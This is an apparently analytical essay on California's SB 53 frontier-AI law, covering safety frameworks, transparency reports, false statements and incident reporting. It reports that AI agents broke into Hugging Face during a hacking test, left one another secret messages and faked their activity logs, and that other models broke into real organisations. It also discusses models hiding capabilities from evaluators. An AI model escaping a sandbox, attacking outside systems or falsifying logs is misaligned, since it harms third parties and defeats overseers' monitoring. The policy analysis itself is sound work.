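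### A firm promise and a hedged one

Suppose two developers write about the risk that a model under test will break out and attack someone else's computers. The first writes, "No model will take a hacking test on a machine that can reach the public internet." The second writes, "We use appropriate safeguards to limit the risks of testing our models."

Suppose each developer runs a hacking test on a machine with a working internet connection. To prove a violation by the developer that made the firm promise, the attorney general must show that the framework covered the model, the test took place and the machine could reach the internet. Network records could establish all of this. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model was harmless or that its rivals do the same, because its promise made no exception for either.

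To prove a violation by the developer that made the hedged promise, the attorney general must show that its safeguards were not appropriate. The Act sets no standard for this, so both sides would call experts to argue about what a careful developer does. The developer could produce a memo in which its staff judged the safeguards sufficient. The state would probably win only in an extreme case, such as if the developer had no safeguards or its engineers had written to one another that the safeguards were useless.

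Real frameworks usually fall between these two. OpenAI writes in its security section that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and egress is traffic leaving it. The attorney general could prove a breach if OpenAI ran a model with no sandbox. An escape from a badly built sandbox, like the one that preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, would not prove a breach, because the sandbox existed. "By default" also allows for exceptions, and OpenAI could argue that the sentence concerns only rogue employees, since it appears in an entry on insider threats.

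A precise promise can also be impossible to enforce. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides a dangerous property during testing produces the same results as a model without it. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control begins when a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. If a developer finds no sign of this ability, the model may lack it or may be hiding it, and an attorney general could not tell which. A developer's promise about its own actions, such as running a named test and stopping at a given score, is much easier to enforce than a promise about the model's internal properties.

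SB 53 lacks the outside determination of safety that SB 1047 would have required, as Seth and Sankarapu point out. But section 22757.15 does impose civil penalties, which they list among the things California dropped, so their conclusion that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047 goes too far.

### What companies had promised before the duty began

Requiring a developer to follow its own framework constrains it only as much as the framework does, so the quality of the frameworks when the law took effect matters. The best measure of that quality comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and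 nuclear power. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Such low scores may be natural in so young a field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, whereas aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks. The gap between this composite and the median company was widest on governance, at 75% against 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. It is hard to blame weak governance on the novelty of the technology, because companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

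The gaps that matter most for enforcement are in the wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions, including pausing development. Several measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking any promise. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. An attorney general who wanted to sue over such a framework would find few commitments as specific as the one about the internet connection.

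The scores warrant caution. Siméon Campos led the 2025 paper that set the benchmark and also co-authored the scoring, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own ideal. The scoring also involved judgement, and it measured whether a document contained a commitment, which tells us little about whether the company honours it. A company with a vague framework may test its models with great care. But section 22757.15 penalises breaches of the framework, so a vague framework protects a careless company from a lawsuit almost as well as it protects a careful one.

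Perversely, if the law had covered all twelve companies on the day of the scoring, Anthropic would probably have had the most promises to break and Cohere the fewest.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its own framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its system card, OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it had used for years to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. This was the first launch to get that label. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but chose to treat it as if it had.

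Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

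OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group whose affiliate had sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

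The ambiguity affects what the state would have to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, the case is easy because OpenAI itself classed the model as High, which leaves only the question of whether the safeguards were in place. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general must also prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

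OpenAI also handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It was unsure whether the model had reached the cyber threshold and assumed that it had. It was also unsure about autonomy, but there it assumed that the model fell short, so the extra safeguards did not apply. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, but the Act does not require a developer to resolve its doubts consistently.

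A representative of the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

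The attorney general did not lead with section 22757.15, the clause California wrote for developers who break their safety promises. That choice is not necessarily a judgment on the framework duty, because an unfair competition case can lead to a court order to change practices, whereas section 22757.15 provides only for a civil penalty. Courts can also treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

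### A separate document for the regulator

In February, the Midas Project could treat the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. In the replies Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what that framework meant but not whether it was binding. Since May, OpenAI has instead designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and also as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

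As a result, the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is no longer in the document that OpenAI designates for California. If OpenAI released a High model without those safeguards today, it could argue that it had departed only from a voluntary policy. The attorney general could respond that OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, and that the newer one relies on the Preparedness Framework for governance details. It is unclear who would win.

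OpenAI may have written the new document simply to meet the requirements of two governments that now demand one, though publishing it three months after the dispute might look suspicious. Combining the two sets of requirements may even have increased OpenAI's legal exposure. Its framework covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because the EU's Code does, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not clearly cover it. The attorney general could try to enforce those passages as part of OpenAI's "own" framework.

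In December 2025, before the duty began, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks a developer ought to do. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

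Anthropic, which had scored highest in December, gave up one of the strongest promises in the industry two months later. SB 53 was in force by then, but Anthropic could still drop the pledge lawfully. If the pledge was only in its voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep it or to explain dropping it. If the pledge was in the statutory framework, Anthropic could remove it as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

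Keeping two documents can be legitimate. A company that promises more than the law requires has good reason to keep the extra promises from becoming grounds for a lawsuit, and it might stop making them if the law gave it no way to separate them from its legal commitments. But the public sees an ambitious policy beside a legal document and can easily assume that the state enforces the ambitious one.

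A second complaint from the Midas Project shows how hard it can be to identify even the binding document. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the group had accused OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI had published no risk tiers under its new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that policy has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance.

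OpenAI's framework commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, doesn't list mitigations by tier, and doesn't expressly promise that OpenAI will publish a model's tier. Forlini's article describes a stricter framework, in which OpenAI commits to giving each model a tier in all four categories, with particular mitigations for each tier.

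The complaint is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the risk that remains. The Act also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. So if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it probably departed from its framework. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives it some leeway, but it would be hard to argue that the assessment was impracticable a few weeks after its own agents had broken into another company.

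### What a mandatory floor is worth

Defenders of the duty can accept nearly all of this and still think it worthwhile. Before 2026, a company could delete its framework whenever it became inconvenient. California now requires large developers to maintain a public framework covering ten subjects, whatever their competitors do. This matters most when companies are racing each other and are tempted to drop whatever slows them down. Even a low standard also helps with companies that join the race late, with no safety team and no wish to pay for one.

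Defenders also argue that a company may avoid weakening its framework if explaining the change in public would be embarrassing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders struggled to tell sensible revisions from retreats because there were no change logs. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a company that weakens its framework to publish its reasons, which employees, reporters and legislators can compare with what the company said earlier.

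The evidence that having to justify changes publicly deters companies from making them is mixed. Anthropic dropped a famous pledge even though doing so brought bad publicity. The pledge was voluntary, so this is not a direct test of the legal duty, but the embarrassment would have been much the same. The GPT-5.3-Codex episode suggests that companies may also be able to avoid amending their frameworks. OpenAI used a safety report to explain what it said a clause had always meant, without first rewriting the clause and publishing its reasons. If a company can change a rule's effect by reinterpreting it, the duty to justify changes will mostly constrain companies that openly acknowledge their changes.

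How much this minimum duty constrains developers therefore depends on how much detail California requires. In their Carnegie report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. But section 22757.12 does not let any agency prescribe that detail. The state can get more detail only by suing over a vague framework and persuading a court that it does not comply, or by asking the legislature to amend the Act.

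The duty has probably had some effect inside companies already. OpenAI's new framework includes tiers for loss of control, which the Midas Project says its older policy lacked, and someone at the company had to decide what belonged in them. This change can't be attributed to California alone, because the EU's Code lists loss of control among the risks that a developer must assess. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI consulted the tiers before the company released GPT-6 Astra.

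## Reports on each model and the ban on false statements

A framework describes how a developer plans to handle dangerous models in general. The public depends on the transparency report to learn what the developer found in a particular model, and the developer must publish that report before or when it releases the model. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that has to write about its tests cannot lawfully invent reassuring results.

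### What a report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish certain facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not its dangers. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a start-up could therefore release a model that gives expert help with nerve agents and comply without disclosing that ability. If the start-up published nothing, it would break the Act but owe no civil penalty under it, because section 22757.15 penalises only large developers.

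A large developer must also summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The Act sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries, and it encourages but does not require disclosures that match industry best practice. A developer could arguably comply with a summary like this: "We assessed the model for weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It stayed below our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part, and no further steps were necessary." Readers would not learn which tests the developer ran, how close the model came to a threshold, or how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities.

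Some lawyers describe the duty as more demanding than this. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a model's capabilities and limitations among the required contents, though the Act mentions neither. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns that developers may need to update existing model cards to reach the "level of specificity mandated by SB 53". Lawyers have good reason to recommend more than the minimum, since no court seems to have decided what counts as a summary. If developers follow such advice, this uncertainty may improve their reports more than the Act's wording does.

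The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the reports with a comparison from the governor's working group. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it, and disclosure at release is supposed to stop AI developers from hiding known risks. The comparison only partly fits, because a developer must summarise only the assessments it conducts under its framework. A tobacco company under the same rule could have kept quiet about any study outside its framework, as long as it did not mislead people about the danger.

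### New and modified models

Developers update their models often, but the Act requires a report only for a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and it defines neither term. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million don't have to write a framework, so they can make this decision without explaining it.

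Suppose a framework promises a new report whenever a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities rises by more than ten points. The attorney general could check whether the developer kept that promise. But if the developer compares each update only with the one before it, it could release six updates in a year that each add four points, and none would trigger a report. The last version would then score 24 points above the one the public read about. The developer could close this gap by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, but the Act does not require it to.

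It can also be unclear whether a smaller model derived from a frontier model needs a report. A fine-tuned version of a frontier model still counts as a frontier model. But developers also train small models from scratch on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. This may take far less than 10^26 operations, and the Act does not specify whether the large model's training counts toward the total. A developer could reasonably conclude that a distilled model needs no report, even if it has gained much of the large model's ability.

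### Models that stay inside the company

The duty to publish begins when a developer *deploys* a model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish its risk results before outside testers could help produce them. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either, no matter how many of them use the model or for how long.

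Internal use can be dangerous because the model may have access that no customer gets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model with such access could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

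A large developer's only reports on internal use are confidential summaries, which it normally sends to Cal OES every three months. In comments that the committee's analysis reproduces, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the quarterly schedule was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The page that leads to the state's submission portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and adds no further requirements. Charnock and colleagues suggest what a useful disclosure would cover. They would ask, for example:

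- how long internal models work without a human steering them, from seconds to days;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing some answers could do harm. For example, a company that revealed a large shift of computing power towards its internal models might push competitors to speed up their own. They therefore recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators and trusted third parties. California has the confidential channel this would need, but it doesn't ask companies these questions.

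It is also unclear what the state will do with the summaries. The Act requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. It exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and restricts them to staff who need to know. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. Legislators might therefore never learn of a serious weakness in a developer's controls that a summary describes. That would block the legislative route for the models the public knows least about but leave the process route open.

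### The ban on false statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For a large developer, it also covers statements about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. On its face, the ban could cover a blog post, testimony to legislators or an interview with the chief executive, because it isn't limited to the documents the Act requires.

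Legislators added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith late in the bill's passage, and the committee's analysis of September 2025 lists it among the changes made to answer opponents. The exemption has a decent rationale, since dangerous capabilities are hard to measure with certainty, and a developer that feared a penalty for every honest mistake would say as little as possible. But it also makes the state's case harder, because the attorney general must now address what the company's staff believed as well as what the model could do.

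Suppose a large developer runs two tests of whether a model increases the risk of biological weapons. In the first, the model answers written questions and scores below the threshold. In the second, novices plan laboratory work with the model's help and do far better than novices without it. The model's transparency report mentions only the first test and states, "Our testing found no significant increase in the risk of biological weapons."

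The attorney general would have to prove that the developer made the statement and that it concerned catastrophic risk, was false or misleading, and was material. With the second test's results, this should not be very hard. "Our testing" suggests all the testing, and although the Act doesn't define "material", a reasonable reader would surely want to know about the novices.

The case would then depend on why the developer left out the second test. If a manager had written, "Drop the novice study or we'll miss the launch," the good-faith defence would fail. The developer would have a strong defence if its scientists had decided before the release that the study was flawed, perhaps because the novices who used the model happened to have more laboratory training, and had recorded their reasons. If the people who wrote the report never looked at the second result, they would have been honest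 but careless, and the state could still win, because the statement must be reasonable as well as sincere.

The state might do better to sue over the missing summary. If the developer ran the novice study under its framework, it had to summarise the study in its report. The good-faith exemption does not apply to the duty to publish. The developer would probably reply that the study was research outside the framework.

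All this assumes that the attorney general knows about the second test. Someone who read only the report would see a low score and have no reason to suspect anything. Like the framework duty, the ban also encourages developers to be vague, because "We believe the model's risks remain acceptable" would be almost impossible to prove false. California's November suit against OpenAI challenges safety statements as misleading, but under older laws.

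### What companies published before the law

The most thorough measure of what AI companies disclose is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies before SB 53 took effect, so its results serve as a baseline.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own information, and the researchers compiled it for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten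 points.

The final average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The researchers also made some indicators stricter and added companies that had never taken part.

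Some of the decline was real, though. Seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

Most of the index covers matters outside SB 53, such as training data and energy use, so the total scores are of little use for judging the new duty. The table shows how six big companies did on three indicators that come close to what a large developer must now summarise.

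| Company and model | Total score | Published risk evaluations at release | Named outside risk evaluators | Published evidence that safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | No | No | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | No | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | No | No | No |

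Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published evaluations of risk at release. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue the company. Even the published results were hard to check, since only IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun its risk tests. SB 53 doesn't require developers to release them.

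The most open companies probably fall outside the Act. IBM said its small Granite model cost about $10 million in total, and AI21 Labs, which came third, reported in 2024 that an earlier model had taken 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the Act's threshold. Companies with larger models are more secretive about computation. Google told the researchers that publishing the number of operations could help competitors work out its methods. Because SB 53 does not require a transparency report to include this number, an outsider who finds no report may not know whether the company broke the law or the model was too small to be covered. Job applicants had the same problem under New York City's hiring law.

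### Did the duty raise practice?

Before SB 53, some major developers published their reports only after releasing the model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. Had SB 53 been in force, each delay would have been a violation if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Google might have argued that its experimental release was mainly for evaluation, but that would have been hard to defend when the public was using the model for its own purposes.

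The 2026 releases with known reports come mostly from companies that were already publishing them. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities. The Midas Project's September complaint against OpenAI was about missing risk tiers, not lateness. None of this shows that the law changed anything. Google, Meta and xAI would be a better test because their 2025 disclosures fell well short of what the Act now requires.

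Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The index supports this for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for the whole industry. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition would give developers a growing incentive to disclose less. The fall in scores makes that worry plausible, but SB 53 would have prevented little of it, because the law does not require developers to name their computing providers or publish technical reports.

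The quarterly summaries of internal risk are probably the biggest change for the leading companies, which had volunteered little about internal use. OpenAI, for instance, mentioned that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. The public part of the duty is less demanding, since Anthropic and OpenAI could both shorten their system cards considerably and still comply.

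## The duty to report incidents

SB 53 requires developers to write a framework and transparency reports before anything goes wrong, and to tell the state when something does. The reporting duty had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agency that receives the incident reports concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

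### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report only *critical safety incidents*, and the text of the Act in AGORA lists four kinds. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, Anthropic would not have to report the theft under this heading until it led to death or injury.

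Catastrophic harm also counts. The Act describes it as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The harm presumably has to reach the scale of such a risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), but the wording leaves some doubt. If a terrorist made a virus with a model's expert help and it killed three people before doctors contained it, the developer could argue that the catastrophe never materialised, even though the danger was catastrophic.

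Loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident if it causes "death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, but financial damage is not. The Act does not define loss of control.

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm. A developer must report that a model used "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Exempting evaluations is reasonable because testers often try to provoke models into deceiving them, and a developer shouldn't have to report each success. The Act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk, so a developer that already considers its models dangerous could argue that one more deception didn't materially increase it.

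### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. The public can also file reports through the same portal, but the agency only has to review those from developers.

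The 24-hour duty to alert the police or another authority to imminent danger applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and every kind except deception requires that the harm has already happened. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. Under the Act's wording, that developer would have no duty to alert anyone until the weapon hurt somebody, unless the model had also deceived the developer. Any reasonable company would call the police anyway, but the committee wanted reporting to catch potential harms before they became catastrophes, and a definition that mostly requires harm to have occurred is badly suited to that.

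Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. A report might reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and officials must weigh these risks before sharing a report with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Developers may also write more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be published. But outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has ever filed a report.

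California could stop receiving incident reports, because Cal OES may let developers comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, which need not require them to send the state any reports. New York's law also accepts federal equivalents but requires developers to send the state a copy.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

The bill began with a broader definition. The table compares the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 with the Act that Newsom signed in September.

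| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or alteration or theft of, model weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
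| Deception of the developer | Any deception that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Legislators amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The committee's September analysis lists the narrower incident definition among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, and describes it as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The amendments broadened only the catastrophic-harm category, and only by lowering its casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

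The opponents had a point about weights, since without a test of harm the draft might have covered an employee who opened the wrong folder. But legislators could have excluded trivial cases without requiring an injury, for instance by covering only outsiders who copy the weights. A developer can't retrieve stolen weights, and a report made after they have helped to injure someone comes too late to prevent that injury.

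The legislature also changed who receives the reports. The July draft sent them to the attorney general, who can sue, but the Act sends them to Cal OES, which cannot enforce the law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, apparently to get information that would help them pass. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. Both were probably large enough to be frontier models under the Act.

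The attack caused no known injury, so it does not meet the Act's definitions of weight theft or loss of control. It was also too small to count as catastrophic harm. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the kind of conduct the agents engaged in, but there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

It is much harder to say whether the incident counts as deception. Mission Local reports that an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log deceives whoever relies on it to monitor the agents. The exemption for evaluations covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so it probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking. SB 53 excludes incidents during evaluations only in the case of deception, although Mission Local describes the exclusion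 as covering all incidents.

The answer therefore depends on whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's controls and attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. If they had done the same to a hospital network, people might have died. OpenAI's best reply came from John Lindsay, who works on security at the company. He told legislators that three unusual conditions had coincided, including reduced safeguards during the tests, and that they did not represent normal deployment. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, which weakens this reply. A court could reasonably rule either way.

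The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the attack. It would have required OpenAI to report the deception even if the deception showed no increase in catastrophic risk. The attack might also have qualified as loss of control, if Hugging Face's clean-up costs counted as damage to its "rights in money or property".

### What Cal OES and legislators concluded

On 10 August, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing that they had scheduled before the news broke (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

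In the quoted remark, Snow does not say which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. He was testifying, not issuing a formal ruling, so the attorney general could still disagree. He also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. Cal OES may have known more than the public, but if it relied on OpenAI's own account, it judged the deception question without the best evidence. OpenAI may also have told the agency about the attack in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

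Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She was speaking about the law in general and did not accuse OpenAI of a breach. Confidentiality may explain some of her uncertainty, because even as chair of the committee that examined the bill, she has no right to see an incident report and must rely on Cal OES or the attorney general to share it.

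She also thought SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state learns, since a very serious cyberattack could still cost less than $1 billion. She applied the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion to loss of control, but a single injury is enough there. The Hugging Face attack meets neither threshold.

In reply, Lindsay said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the event until OpenAI had finished its investigation. OpenAI had publicly disclosed its models' role on 21 July, so if the attack was a critical safety incident, the 15 days to report it had run out by 5 August. Lindsay is a security specialist, and OpenAI's lawyers may already have reached a view. But his answer suggests how a developer could delay reporting. Under the Act, the 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", and a company could claim that it has discovered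 only an unexplained event until it classifies it.

### The same attack under New York and Illinois law

New York and Illinois had both finalized their laws before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident word for word. So, like California's law, it would have covered the attack only if the agents' deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

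New York's Act gives a developer less room to delay. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so the developer cannot gain time by postponing the legal classification. The report goes to the state's new AI office and is exempt from New York's public records law.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify if New Yorkers could use it. The unreleased prototype might not qualify if OpenAI had built and run it entirely outside New York, so an attack by that model alone could fall outside the Act. But New York's office could probably use its existing rule-making power to make developers report attacks like this one.

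Illinois's SB 315, whose definitions nearly match California's, would probably also have missed the attack unless the deception clause applied. The main difference is who receives incident reports. According to National Law Review, developers must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, so the official who can sue would see every report. New York's office only has to consider sending reports to the attorney general.

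### How the public found out

The reports are confidential, so the public would have learned nothing from a filing about Hugging Face. People learned of the 2026 incidents in other ways, and some of the news came late.

OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face incident fairly quickly, on 21 July, eight days after the end of the period that the outside investigators examined. That was within the time it would have had to report the incident to the state. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, supplied much of the detail about the incident in late August, under an agreement that limited what they could examine.

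Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had then reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their test environments. Guru instead said that a test environment run by an outside partner had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that the models believed they were still in an exercise. If OpenAI had reported its incidents confidentially to Cal OES, Anthropic might never have searched its logs.

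Anthropic's cases were even further from the reporting threshold than OpenAI's, since Guru described neither an injury nor any deception of Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, and the Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Guru suggested that legislators reconsider the computing threshold, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

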